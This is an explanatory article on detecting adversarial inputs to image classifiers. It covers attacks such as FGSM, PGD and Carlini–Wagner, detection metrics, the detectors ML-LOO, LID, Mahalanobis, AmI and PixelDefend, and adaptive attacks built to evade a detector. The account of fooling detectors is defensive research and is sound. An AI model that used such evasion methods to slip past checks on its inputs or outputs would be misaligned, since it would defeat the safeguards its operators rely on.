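# Detecting adversarial inputs by leave-one-out, masking, likelihood and reconstruction: ML-LOO, Argos and similar detectors

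## What an adversarial-input detector does and how it is judged

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most of the research deals with image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and return a probability for each class on a fixed list. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. An adversarial-input detector is a test that runs alongside the classifier and labels each input either adversarial or clean, where clean means only that nobody has tampered with it.

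The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, labelled correctly, and shifted its pixel values by 0.007, which on the network's input scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A person cannot tell the two pictures apart. The network's confidence was 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the figure. Such changes can still fool a classifier after printing. OpenAI describes a printed picture of a washer that a classifier labels "safe" after someone photographs the page with an ordinary smartphone.

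Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect using a model that multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size *m*, and the attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by ε·*m*·*n*. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel value moves by more than ε. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for much the same thing to happen. This makes detection difficult because each pixel may look normal on its own. A detector has to find evidence in the input as a whole, or in how the classifier's output responds to it.

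*Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (Kiani, Awan and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the setup for its detector, Argos. A classifier *F* receives an input *z* and outputs a label *F*(*z*). The detector *D* receives both the input and the label, and outputs 0 for clean or 1 for adversarial. If the output is 1, the system rejects the label or at least raises an alert. The detector normally computes a numerical score for the input and outputs 1 if the score passes a threshold. Some scores are suspicious when they are high, such as the disagreement between two images, and others when they are low, such as the probability under a model of normal data.

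Much of a detector's appeal is that it leaves the classifier unchanged. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) contrast detection with defences that alter the classifier's training, which often need more computation or data and can reduce accuracy. But when a detector flags a clean input, the system refuses to classify it.

### The attacks

An attack needs some measure of how much it has changed an image. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L0 distance is the number of values that differ. Some attacks fix a budget, written ε, and do as much damage as they can within it; others look for the smallest change that alters the label. Six of them recur in experiments on detectors:

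- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the classifier's loss (the measure of error that training minimises), and then shifts all the values by ε at once. In symbols, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where x is the original image and J the loss.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of the same sort, and after each step pulls back any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original.
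- The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimises the distance from the original plus a penalty that vanishes once a wrong class leads the right one by a chosen margin.
- DeepFool treats the classifier as linear in the neighbourhood of the image, computes the shortest L2 step to the decision boundary (the surface on which two classes tie), and repeats this until the label changes.
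- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, greedily picks the pixel values to alter, so as to keep the L0 distance small.
- The Boundary Attack needs only the classifier's predicted labels, and moves a misclassified image along the decision boundary towards the original by trial and error, at the price of a great many queries.

DeepFool, the Boundary Attack and C&W with its margin at zero all minimize the L2 change, so their examples tend to lie just across the decision boundary, where the classifier has only modest confidence in the wrong label. Higher confidence generally requires a larger change. Yang and colleagues controlled confidence directly through the C&W margin, using 0 for low-confidence examples and 50 for high-confidence ones. With PGD, they got a similar range by raising the budget from 0.005 to 0.03, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. FGSM was designed for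 speed rather than a minimal change, but it can also produce high-confidence errors. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

These differences matter because a detector can do well against large changes and badly against small ones, or the reverse. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise researchers never to test with FGSM alone, because many defences stop it almost completely but offer little protection against other attacks.

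### Detection rate, false alarms and AUC

Researchers measure a detector by running it on a set of adversarial examples and a set of clean inputs. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags. The false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Both rates depend on the threshold, as the invented scores below show for 100 clean inputs and 100 adversarial examples. A higher score means the input is more suspicious.

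| Score | Clean inputs with this score | Adversarial examples with this score | False-positive rate if the alarm starts at this score | Detection rate if the alarm starts at this score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 4 | 70 | 5% | 80% |
| 2 | 5 | 16 | 10% | 96% |
| 1 | 90 | 4 | 100% | 100% |

With the threshold at 2, the detector catches 96 of the 100 adversarial examples and wrongly rejects 10 of the 100 clean inputs. At 3, it catches 80 adversarial examples and wrongly rejects 5 clean inputs. At 4, it catches 10 and wrongly rejects 1.

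The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate, with one point for each possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a random adversarial example scores as more suspicious than a random clean input, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for uninformative scores and 1 for scores that separate the two groups perfectly. The scores in the table have an AUC of 0.94.

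A detector can have a high AUC and still miss nine attacks in ten at a false-positive rate of 1%. The AUC averages the detection rate over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, so the range from 0 to 1% contributes at most 0.01 to it. A detector that caught no attacks in that range could still have an AUC of 0.99.

Real detectors can also combine a high AUC with a low detection rate at a strict false-positive rate. Yang and colleagues tested their detector, ML-LOO, on C&W examples aimed at a DenseNet classifier for CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. The AUC was 0.958, but the detection rate was 88% at a false-positive rate of 10%, 66% at 5%, and only 7% at 1%. An earlier detector in the same comparison, which measures how far a network's internal features lie from those typical of each class, reached an AUC of 0.945 against C&W on a different CIFAR-100 classifier, and its detection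 rate at a 1% false-positive rate rounded to zero. Each test used 1,000 clean images, so the 1% threshold depends on about ten of them, and a few unusual images can change the detection rate considerably.

The acceptable false-positive rate depends on the use, and where attacks are rare, even a 1% rate may produce more false alarms than true ones. Yang and colleagues report detection rates at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, while Kiani and colleagues fix the false-positive rate at 5%, so readers need to check that the headline figures use the same rate before comparing them. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the ROC curve for any defence that rejects inputs. The curve shows how much clean data each threshold would reject.

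A detector's measured performance also depends on which inputs are counted. Kiani and colleagues leave out failed attacks, meaning altered images that do not make the classifier err, and call this common practice. On a set of German traffic signs, FGSM succeeded only 48% of the time even with the largest budget they tried, so the detection rate there covers about half of the images the attack produced. Yang and colleagues used only clean test images that the classifier had labelled correctly, which excluded its ordinary mistakes, and detectors often flag those. Such flags are strictly false alarms, because the inputs are clean, but Kiani and colleagues point out that an operator of a safety-critical system might be glad of the warning.

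### Three kinds of evidence

A detector can score an input by how the prediction changes when part of the input is removed. Yang and colleagues mask one pixel value at a time and record how far the probability of the predicted class drops, which they call leave-one-out attribution. The drops varied more across an adversarial image than across a clean one. The researchers conjecture that attacks push images into an unstable region of the classifier's decision surface. If so, the signal should be strongest near the decision boundary. Consistent with this, they found that this simple form of the test has trouble when attacks vary in confidence.

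Other detectors use likelihood, the probability or probability density that a generative model trained on normal data assigns to an input. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that classifiers work well on natural data and fail at points with low probability under the data distribution. On this view, an improbable input is suspicious whatever the classifier outputs for it. Likelihood is less useful against small changes, which may barely alter it. Kiani and colleagues, for example, found it a strong signal against PGD and C&W but a weak one against DeepFool.

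A detector can also simplify or rebuild the input and compare the copy with the original, either directly or by running both through the classifier. Argos regenerates parts of the image from the pixels above them and the predicted label. When the label is wrong, the regenerated parts begin to resemble some other object and no longer match the original. This depends on the true and false classes looking different, and Kiani and colleagues concede that a long-haired cat labelled "dog" might well go undetected.

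Some detectors combine these sources. Argos takes four measurements. Two compare the image with its rebuilt copies, one is the likelihood of the image, and one is the likelihood of the classifier's internal representation of the image. Kiani and colleagues combined them because no single measurement worked well against every attack they tried.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

All six attacks listed above can be run against the classifier alone. An attack is fixed if the attacker runs it without knowing about the detector. An adaptive attack also takes the detector into account, so the altered image must be misclassified and keep its detector score on the clean side of the threshold. Attackers often do this by adding a term for the detector's score to the objective the attack already optimises. Kiani and colleagues built an adaptive attack against Argos that sought a misclassification while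 keeping both likelihoods at levels normal for the false label.

Papers in this literature use "black-box" in different senses. Kiani and colleagues call an attack "black-box" when the attacker knows every weight of the classifier but nothing about the detector, which makes it a fixed attack. Yang and colleagues apply the term to the Boundary Attack because it works without access to the classifier's gradients. An attack can meet either definition without meeting the other.

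Carlini and colleagues consider tests against fixed attacks "of very limited utility". They start from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a defender should assume the adversary knows how the defence works. The defender may keep only small, replaceable secrets, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input. Researchers have tuned existing attacks against existing defences, so an off-the-shelf attack may fail against a new detector only because nobody has adjusted it yet.

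I think of a detection rate against a fixed attack as an upper bound on the rate against an informed attacker, because an informed attacker can always use the fixed attack if they find nothing better.

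## ML-LOO: masking one feature at a time

ML-LOO, short for multi-layer leave-one-out, is the detector that masks one pixel value at a time. Yang and colleagues published it at the AAAI conference in 2020. A simple form uses only the classifier's output, and the full form, properly called ML-LOO, also uses neurons inside the network.

### Attributions and their spread

A colour image contains d = height × width × 3 pixel values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The detector treats each value as a separate feature. Let c be the class that the classifier predicts for image x, and f_c(x) the probability it gives that class. The leave-one-out attribution of feature i is

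φᵢ(x) = f_c(x) − f_c(x₍ᵢ₎)

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the same image with feature i set to a reference value such as 0. A positive attribution means that the feature supported the prediction, since the probability fell without it. A negative one means that the classifier became more confident once the feature was gone. The class c stays fixed throughout, even if masking a feature puts some other class on top.

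The simple detector tests for the wider scatter of attributions that Yang and colleagues saw in adversarial images:

1. Run the classifier on the image and record the predicted class and its probability.
2. Set one feature to 0, run the classifier again, and record how far the probability of the predicted class has dropped. Restore the feature and move on to the next, until there is an attribution for all d of them.
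3. Sort the attributions and subtract the 25th percentile from the 75th. The result is the interquartile range, a measure of dispersion.
4. Flag the image if the interquartile range exceeds a threshold. The operator sets this threshold on clean images, so that only an acceptable share of them exceed it.

Here is an invented example with eight features, where the 25th percentile is the second-lowest attribution and the 75th is the sixth-lowest.

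| Image | Attributions in order | 25th percentile | 75th percentile | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | −0.20, −0.10, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Suppose the classifier's confidence is 0.98 on the clean image and 0.60 on the adversarial one. Masking any one feature of the clean image leaves the confidence at 0.95 or higher. In the adversarial image, masking one feature can cut the confidence to 0.30, and masking another can raise it to 0.80. A threshold of 0.05 on the largest change in confidence would separate the two images.

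The interquartile range is not affected by a few extreme values. If one feature of the clean image had an attribution of 0.60 instead of 0.03, the interquartile range would still be 0.02, but the standard deviation would jump from 0.01 to 0.20. That is higher than the adversarial image's 0.15, so a detector using the standard deviation could raise a false alarm over a single influential pixel. A detector using the interquartile range, however, can miss an attack that makes only a small share of the features unstable.

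In the appendix to their preprint, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared the interquartile range with the standard deviation and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the attributions from their median. All three measures separated clean from adversarial CIFAR-10 images well, but the interquartile range had the highest AUC against each attack they tried (C&W, JSMA and PGD).

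### Why the spread grows near the decision boundary

Yang and colleagues do not derive their conjecture about unstable regions of the decision surface. The following calculation, which is not theirs, gives one reason to expect a wide spread near the boundary.

Take a classifier with two classes. It computes a score z, positive when the predicted class leads, and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of this curve is p(1 − p). So if masking feature i lowers the score by a small amount Δzᵢ, the attribution is roughly

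φᵢ ≈ p(1 − p) · Δzᵢ

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every feature of the image, so the interquartile range of the attributions is about p(1 − p) times that of the score changes. The factor is 0.2475 at a confidence of 0.55 and 0.0099 at 0.99, so identical score changes would produce attributions spread 25 times as widely at the lower confidence. With more than two classes, the same factor appears, and z becomes the predicted class's score minus a weighted average of the other classes' scores.

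This approximation holds only for small changes. If masking a feature lowered the score by 5 at a confidence of 0.99, the probability would fall to 0.40, a drop of 0.59, whereas the formula gives a drop of 0.05. But masking one pixel value out of thousands will rarely change the score that much.

The factor is large for examples just past the boundary, such as those from DeepFool, the Boundary Attack and C&W with a margin of zero. It is equally large for a clean image classified with low confidence, such as a blurred cat labeled "cat" with a probability of 0.55, so the simple detector may well flag that image too. An adversarial example with a confidence of 0.99 has a small factor and may pass, unless the attack has also made the score changes much more uneven.

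The simple detector therefore partly measures confidence. An operator could threshold the confidence itself with a single run of the classifier, but Yang and colleagues do not report comparing the two. Their results therefore do not show how much leave-one-out attribution adds when an attack stops near the boundary. They also use only clean images that the classifier labels correctly, which tends to remove low-confidence predictions because classifiers make more mistakes when their confidence is low.

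### Adding the middle layers

To detect confident adversarial examples, the full detector uses earlier layers of the network. An adversarial image starts out almost identical to the original but ends up in a different class, so its internal representation must move away from the original's as it passes through the layers. Yang and colleagues expected neurons in the middle layers to retain signs of uncertainty that have disappeared from the final probability. The calculation above suggests the same, because a middle-layer neuron's output has not gone through the conversion that shrinks every effect when p is close to 1.

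If fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n, the attribution of feature i for that neuron is fₙ(x) − fₙ(x₍ᵢ₎). The detector computes this for every feature and takes the interquartile range, which gives one dispersion value per neuron. Neurons work on different scales, so a dispersion of 2 may be ordinary for one and extreme for another. A logistic regression, which is a weighted sum converted into a probability, combines the values:

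score = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here sₙ is the dispersion for neuron n, and the constant b and the weights w come from training on images labelled clean or adversarial. The full detector therefore needs examples of attacks, while the simple detector needs only clean images to set its threshold.

An image with d features takes d + 1 forward passes (runs of the classifier), one for the intact image and one for each masked copy. A 28 × 28 greyscale image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, takes 785 passes, and a 32 × 32 colour image from CIFAR-10 takes 3,073. A 224 × 224 colour photograph, a common input size for larger classifiers, would take 150,529. Using the middle layers adds no passes, since each pass computes their outputs anyway. The masked copies are independent, so a computer can process them in batches, but the total computation stays the same. Yang and colleagues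 name the number of passes as a limitation and suggest masking a random sample of pixels instead.

Gradient-based attribution takes less computation because one backward pass through the network covers all the features at once. Integrated Gradients, for example, averages the gradient at a series of points between a blank image and the real one. Yang and colleagues tried it in place of masking on CIFAR-10, where it worked reasonably well, but less well than leave-one-out or the detectors that combine several layers. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) used a related method in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*. They computed Shapley values for the units in a classifier's internal layers. A unit's Shapley value is its average contribution across many combinations of the other units. They then trained a neural network to tell clean patterns of these values from adversarial ones.

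### The three rival detectors

Yang and colleagues compared ML-LOO with three earlier detectors that also leave the classifier unchanged. All three examine an image's features at a hidden layer. These features are the numbers the layer produces, and one can picture them as a point in a space with many dimensions.

KD+BU, which Feinman and colleagues proposed in 2017, combines two measurements. The kernel density (KD) is high when many training images of the predicted class lie close to the new image in feature space. The Bayesian uncertainty (BU) is high when randomly switching off some of the network's neurons changes the prediction a lot. Low density and high uncertainty each suggest that the image may be adversarial.

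LID, or local intrinsic dimensionality, comes from Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. The volume of a ball in m dimensions grows in proportion to the radius to the power m. One can therefore estimate the dimension of the data around a point from how quickly neighbours accumulate as the radius grows. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

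LID = −1 / [average of log(rᵢ / r_k)]

With four neighbours at distances of 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, the estimate is 1.7. With neighbours at 8, 9, 9.5 and 10, it is 10.5. A high value means the neighbours are all about equally far away.

Ma and colleagues argue that clean images lie close to low-dimensional surfaces, while an attack can usually alter every pixel value and so push the image off its surface. The altered image's neighbours then tend to come from several surfaces, which raises the estimate of local dimension. In their example, two points have the same kernel density and the same average distance to their neighbours, but the estimate is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one. The detector computes an estimate at each layer and passes these estimates to a classifier trained on clean, adversarial and randomly noisy images. Batches of 100 training images were large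 enough for the detector to work.

The Mahalanobis detector, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class. It then measures how far a new image lies from the nearest class centre, adjusting for how much features normally vary and how they vary together. A logistic regression combines the distances from several layers.

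### Results when the detector has trained on the attack

Yang and colleagues used a small convolutional network for MNIST and two standard image classifiers, a 20-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet, for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For every attack, they made 2,000 adversarial examples. They trained ML-LOO, LID and the Mahalanobis detector on 1,000 of these and their clean originals, then tested on the remaining 1,000 pairs. Each detector was therefore tested only on the attack it had trained on. These attacks were not adapted to the detectors. In a separate test, an attacker who knew about ML-LOO fooled both it and the classifier on 36% of images.

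These are the results for C&W on CIFAR-10, with detection rates at three false-positive rates:

| Classifier | Detector | AUC | Detected at 1% | Detected at 5% | Detected at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | ML-LOO | 0.995 | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| ResNet | LID | 0.990 | 55% | 98% | 99% |
| ResNet | Mahalanobis | 0.962 | 57% | 95% | 95% |
| ResNet | KD+BU | 0.623 | 1% | 9% | 22% |
| DenseNet | ML-LOO | 0.977 | 33% | 84% | 98% |
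| DenseNet | LID | 0.958 | 30% | 79% | 91% |
| DenseNet | Mahalanobis | 0.966 | 48% | 91% | 94% |
| DenseNet | KD+BU | 0.679 | 6% | 13% | 22% |

On the ResNet, ML-LOO outperforms LID only at the strictest setting. On the DenseNet, ML-LOO has the highest AUC, but the Mahalanobis detector catches more attacks at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. An operator who could not tolerate rejecting one clean image in ten would do better with the Mahalanobis detector on the DenseNet.

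The other attacks on CIFAR-10 show a similar split. This table compares ML-LOO's detection rate with that of the best competing detector in each case, at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Attack | ResNet: ML-LOO | ResNet: best rival | DenseNet: ML-LOO | DenseNet: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 86% | 57% (Mahalanobis) | 33% | 48% (Mahalanobis) |
| DeepFool | 89% | 60% (Mahalanobis) | 24% | 51% (Mahalanobis) |
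| Boundary Attack | 92% | 64% (LID) | 31% | 62% (Mahalanobis) |
| JSMA | 46% | 49% (LID) | 12% | 41% (Mahalanobis) |
| PGD | 96% | 54% (KD+BU) | 99% | 69% (KD+BU) |
| FGSM | 82% | 29% (LID) | 99% | 17% (KD+BU) |

At a 10% false-positive rate, ML-LOO caught at least 96% of the examples in all twelve cases. On the DenseNet, however, the Mahalanobis detector caught more C&W, DeepFool and Boundary examples at the 1% rate, and its AUC was marginally higher on the last two. Yang and colleagues' claim that ML-LOO is superior against every attack that minimises the L2 or L∞ distance, which covers everything in the table except JSMA, is therefore too strong for that network. ML-LOO's clearest advantage is against PGD and FGSM.

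On MNIST, ML-LOO's AUC rounded to 1.000 against all six attacks. LID matched it on four and fell behind on PGD (0.902) and FGSM (0.780). The masking value may have made MNIST unusually easy for ML-LOO. About four-fifths of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. If the software stores black as 0, masking those pixels changes nothing, so their attributions are exactly zero, and so is the interquartile range of a clean image. An attack that brightens many background pixels, even slightly, can push the range above zero. The detector could then be responding to the changed background, regardless of the decision surface. Colour photographs rarely contain so many exact zeros, so the CIFAR results are a better guide.

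Detection was harder on CIFAR-100, where ML-LOO detected 33% of C&W examples on the ResNet at a 1% false-positive rate, 70% at 5% and 92% at 10%. At the 10% rate, LID detected only 1% of them and the Mahalanobis detector detected 80%.

The main table contains an error in the CIFAR-100 results for the DenseNet. One half of the table covers C&W, PGD and FGSM, and the other covers JSMA, DeepFool and the Boundary Attack, but in the DenseNet rows all 48 figures in one half are repeated exactly in the other. The preprint and the conference version both have this error, so these rows are unreliable for comparing individual attacks.

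The figures probably belong to JSMA, DeepFool and the Boundary Attack. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the Mahalanobis detector's AUCs for those three attacks were 0.907, 0.953 and 0.956, close to the duplicated 0.916, 0.947 and 0.951. Its AUCs for C&W, PGD and FGSM were further away, at 0.945, 0.966 and 0.875. ML-LOO also had an AUC of at least 0.997 against PGD and FGSM on every other CIFAR classifier, but the duplicated rows list 0.971 and 0.974. If this is right, the 7% detection rate given earlier for C&W on this network is a result for JSMA, but the point about AUC still holds.

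### Attacks of varying confidence

A real attacker can choose how confident the model will be in its wrong prediction. Earlier researchers had found that LID performs badly when this confidence varies, and Ma and colleagues had left the problem for future work. Yang and colleagues tested all four detectors on attacks of varying confidence, using the CIFAR-10 ResNet.

For the C&W attack, they drew the confidence margin at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29, which gave the adversarial examples roughly the same spread of confidence as the clean images. They trained the detectors on 1,000 of these mixed-confidence examples and their originals, then tested them on new mixed-confidence examples, low-confidence examples with a margin of 0, and high-confidence examples with a margin of 50. They repeated the experiment with PGD, drawing the perturbation budget from eight values between 1/255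 and 8/255.

| Test examples | ML-LOO: AUC | Detected at 1% | Detected at 5% | Detected at 10% | Best rival: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, low confidence | 0.711 | 12% | 21% | 34% | 0.641 (Mahalanobis) |
| C&W, mixed | 0.840 | 25% | 42% | 59% | 0.649 (LID) |
| C&W, high confidence | 0.988 | 87% | 94% | 97% | 0.966 (Mahalanobis) |
| PGD, low confidence | 0.767 | 9% | 23% | 33% | 0.606 (KD+BU) |
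| PGD, mixed | 0.953 | 60% | 77% | 84% | 0.813 (Mahalanobis) |
| PGD, high confidence | 0.996 | 89% | 98% | 99% | 0.962 (Mahalanobis) |

ML-LOO had the highest AUC in all six tests. Its lead was widest on mixed C&W examples, but it still missed three in four of them at a 1% false-positive rate. LID's AUC on the low-confidence C&W examples was 0.445, which is below chance and means that it tended to give clean images higher suspicion scores than adversarial ones.

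ML-LOO did worst on the low-confidence examples, although the simple detector should do best near the boundary. The training set is the likely reason. KD+BU's figures for low-confidence C&W examples are identical to its figures in the main comparison, which suggests that Yang and colleagues used the same low-confidence examples in both. If so, ML-LOO's AUC on those examples was 0.995 after training on similar ones and 0.711 after training on the mixture.

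The larger changes behind confident attacks probably have stronger effects in the middle layers. The logistic regression has only one weight for each neuron, so weights that pick out the large changes in the mixture may do little to detect an example that has barely crossed the boundary.

KD+BU's figures are also the same in the main comparison and the high-confidence PGD test, which used a budget of 0.03. The 96% detection rate for PGD on the ResNet therefore seems to be for attacks with a fairly large budget. When trained on mixed examples, ML-LOO caught 9% of attacks with a budget of 0.005 at the same false-positive rate.

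### Attacks missing from the training set

An operator cannot know in advance which attack to train on. Yang and colleagues therefore trained each detector on C&W examples alone and tested it on the other five attacks, again with the CIFAR-10 ResNet. The results for ML-LOO were:

| Test attack | Trained on the same attack: AUC | Trained on the same attack: detected at 1% | Trained on C&W: AUC | Trained on C&W: detected at 1% | Trained on C&W: detected at 10% |
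|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.994 | 89% | 0.992 | 72% | 99% |
| Boundary Attack | 0.997 | 92% | 0.994 | 82% | 99% |
| JSMA | 0.981 | 46% | 0.984 | 45% | 99% |
| PGD, mixed budgets | 0.953 | 60% | 0.879 | 21% | 65% |
| FGSM | 0.997 | 82% | 0.796 | 4% | 37% |

The PGD row uses the mixed-confidence results for comparison because KD+BU's figures in the transfer test match its figures in those results, not those in the main comparison.

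The detector trained on C&W examples also worked well on DeepFool, the Boundary Attack and JSMA. The first two, like C&W, minimise the L2 change and stop near the decision boundary. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget, and the detector caught only 4% of its examples at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with the 1% that flagging images at random would have caught.

Yang and colleagues conclude that all the detectors can catch attacks they were not trained on, and that ML-LOO has a significantly higher detection rate when false positives are few. Neither conclusion fits FGSM, even though it is the simplest of the six attacks and needs only one gradient. At a 5% false-positive rate, ML-LOO caught 14% of FGSM examples, fewer than any of the other three detectors, and the best of those caught only 22%.

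A more recent detector also did worse against FGSM than PGD. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a method tested mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model. With the same settings, it reached an AUC of 0.982 against PGD and 0.880 against FGSM on adversarial examples for an 18-layer ResNet and CIFAR-10. The AUC was 0.972 against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and 0.888 against Square, which needs no gradients.

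### How much depends on tuning

The ranking of the rival detectors differs between papers. Yang and colleagues found that LID outperformed the Mahalanobis detector on C&W examples for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet, with AUCs of 0.990 and 0.962. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, which introduced the Mahalanobis detector, reports 0.822 for LID and 0.958 for its own method on the same data set, type of classifier and attack. The two experiments used different trained networks and possibly different attack settings, but the gap of 0.17 between LID's two AUCs is far larger than most of the differences between methods within either paper.

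Some of this variation comes from settings that researchers choose separately for each attack. *Unity is strength* (2021), which combines LID and the Mahalanobis detector with a third detector, lists the settings that worked best. On CIFAR-10, LID did best with 90 neighbours against BIM (another name for PGD) and with 20 against DeepFool, but an operator has to pick one number before an attack arrives.

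KD+BU has also done poorly elsewhere. *MEAD* (2022), which tests detectors against several attacks at once, found it worse than random guessing in most settings on CIFAR-10. Beating KD+BU is therefore weak evidence for ML-LOO, and the comparisons with LID and the Mahalanobis detector matter more.

AmI ("Attacks Meet Interpretability") is the clearest example of how much a detector's results can depend on tuning. Yang and colleagues call this 2018 detector for face-recognition models the work most closely related to theirs. It finds the neurons that respond to recognisable parts of a face, such as the eyes or the nose, strengthens them, weakens the rest, and flags the image if the predicted identity changes. Its published detection rate was 97% for one attack that alters a patch of the image. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, re-ran AmI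 with the original code and data and got 19% at the default setting of β, the parameter that controls the strengthening. They recovered the 97% by changing β from 60 to 8, and matched the published results for other attacks only by choosing a different β for nearly every one.

Ma and Ye also point out that the original AmI test set contained no clean images, so it could not reveal false alarms. ML-LOO's evaluation avoids this flaw by reporting detection at fixed false-positive rates. In Ma and Ye's test with C&W images, AmI with β set to 5 caught all 1,320 images that had fooled the classifier, but it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 altered images that the classifier had still labelled correctly.

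## PixelDefend: flagging images that a generative model finds improbable

ML-LOO uses the classifier's internal neurons and trains on adversarial examples. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) described a detector in *PixelDefend* that does neither. They trained a generative model on clean images and flagged any input that the model gave an unusually low likelihood. They hypothesized that adversarial examples lie mostly in regions of low probability, where the classifier had too few training images to learn from. They used the name PixelDefend for a second step that repairs the image, but later researchers use it for the detector too.

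### One probability per pixel value

The generative model is PixelCNN, a neural network that works through an image from left to right along each row, and from the top row to the bottom. At each pixel value, it outputs a probability for each of the 256 values that could come next, given all the values before. Multiplying together the probabilities of the values that actually occur gives the likelihood of the whole image:

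p(x) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Any probability distribution over images factors in this way, so only the network's estimates of the individual probabilities are approximate. The next value might have a probability of 0.5 in a patch of clear sky, where it is easy to predict, and 0.02 among leaves.

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, so the product is far too small to handle directly. Researchers therefore take its logarithm and divide by the number of values:

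bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / d

A lower figure means a more probable image. A model that gave all 256 values the same probability would score 8 bits per dimension on every image. The PixelCNN that Song and colleagues trained averaged 3.0 on CIFAR-10 test images.

For example, suppose an image has four values, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. They contribute 1, 3, 2 and 2 bits, which is 8 in total, or 2 bits per dimension. An attacker then changes the third value to one with a probability of 1/64, which contributes 6 bits. The change also worsens the prediction of the fourth value, whose probability drops to 1/8. The total rises to 13 bits, or 3.25 per dimension.

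Raw likelihoods can make small differences look large. For a CIFAR-10 image, an increase of 0.01 bits per dimension adds up to 31 bits, which makes the image nearly two billion times less probable. Song and colleagues report that adversarial examples typically have likelihoods several orders of magnitude below those of clean images, but a gap of that size may be negligible compared with the normal variation among clean images.

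### Turning the likelihood into a p-value

To decide how low is too low, the detector ranks the input's likelihood among those of the N training images. If T of the training images are no more probable than the input, then

p-value = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

Suppose 1,249 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are no more probable than a new image. The p-value is 1,250 / 50,001, or 0.025, so a detector with a threshold of 0.05 flags the image. If the number were 14,999, the p-value would be 0.30 and the image would pass. An image less probable than every training image gets the lowest possible p-value, 1 / 50,001.

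The p-value is the share of normal images that would look at least as improbable as the input, not the probability that the input is clean. Users can set the false-positive rate directly by choosing a threshold on the p-value. If clean inputs come from the same distribution as the training images, their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.05 flags 5% of them. A model that had memorised its training images would give new clean images lower p-values and raise more false alarms, but Song and colleagues found that the p-values of clean test images were almost evenly spread.

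The test is one-tailed, so an image that is more probable than every training image gets a p-value of 1 and always passes.

### What the test detects

Song and colleagues attacked a 62-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. They present detection results as histograms and ROC curves. The test worked especially well against FGSM and PGD. For DeepFool and C&W, the p-values were closer to uniform but still clearly not uniform.

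They also added random noise of up to 8 to each pixel value. A detector with a threshold of 4.5 bits per dimension would flag 98.74% of the 10,000 noisy test images and 1.75% of the clean versions. But the ResNet still classified 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92% of the clean ones. The detector responds to disturbed pixels whether or not they affect the classifier, so it could raise many false alarms on images from a camera noisier than the one used for the training images.

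The noise experiment also weakens the hypothesis behind the method, because it shows that a classifier can do well on very improbable images. Song and colleagues reply that tolerance of noise is a property of particular networks, not of the data. They define a classifier that copies the ResNet on images below 4.5 bits and guesses at random on the rest. It would get about 91% of clean images right but only 11% of noisy ones. Such a classifier could exist, but the ResNets that people use do not behave this way.

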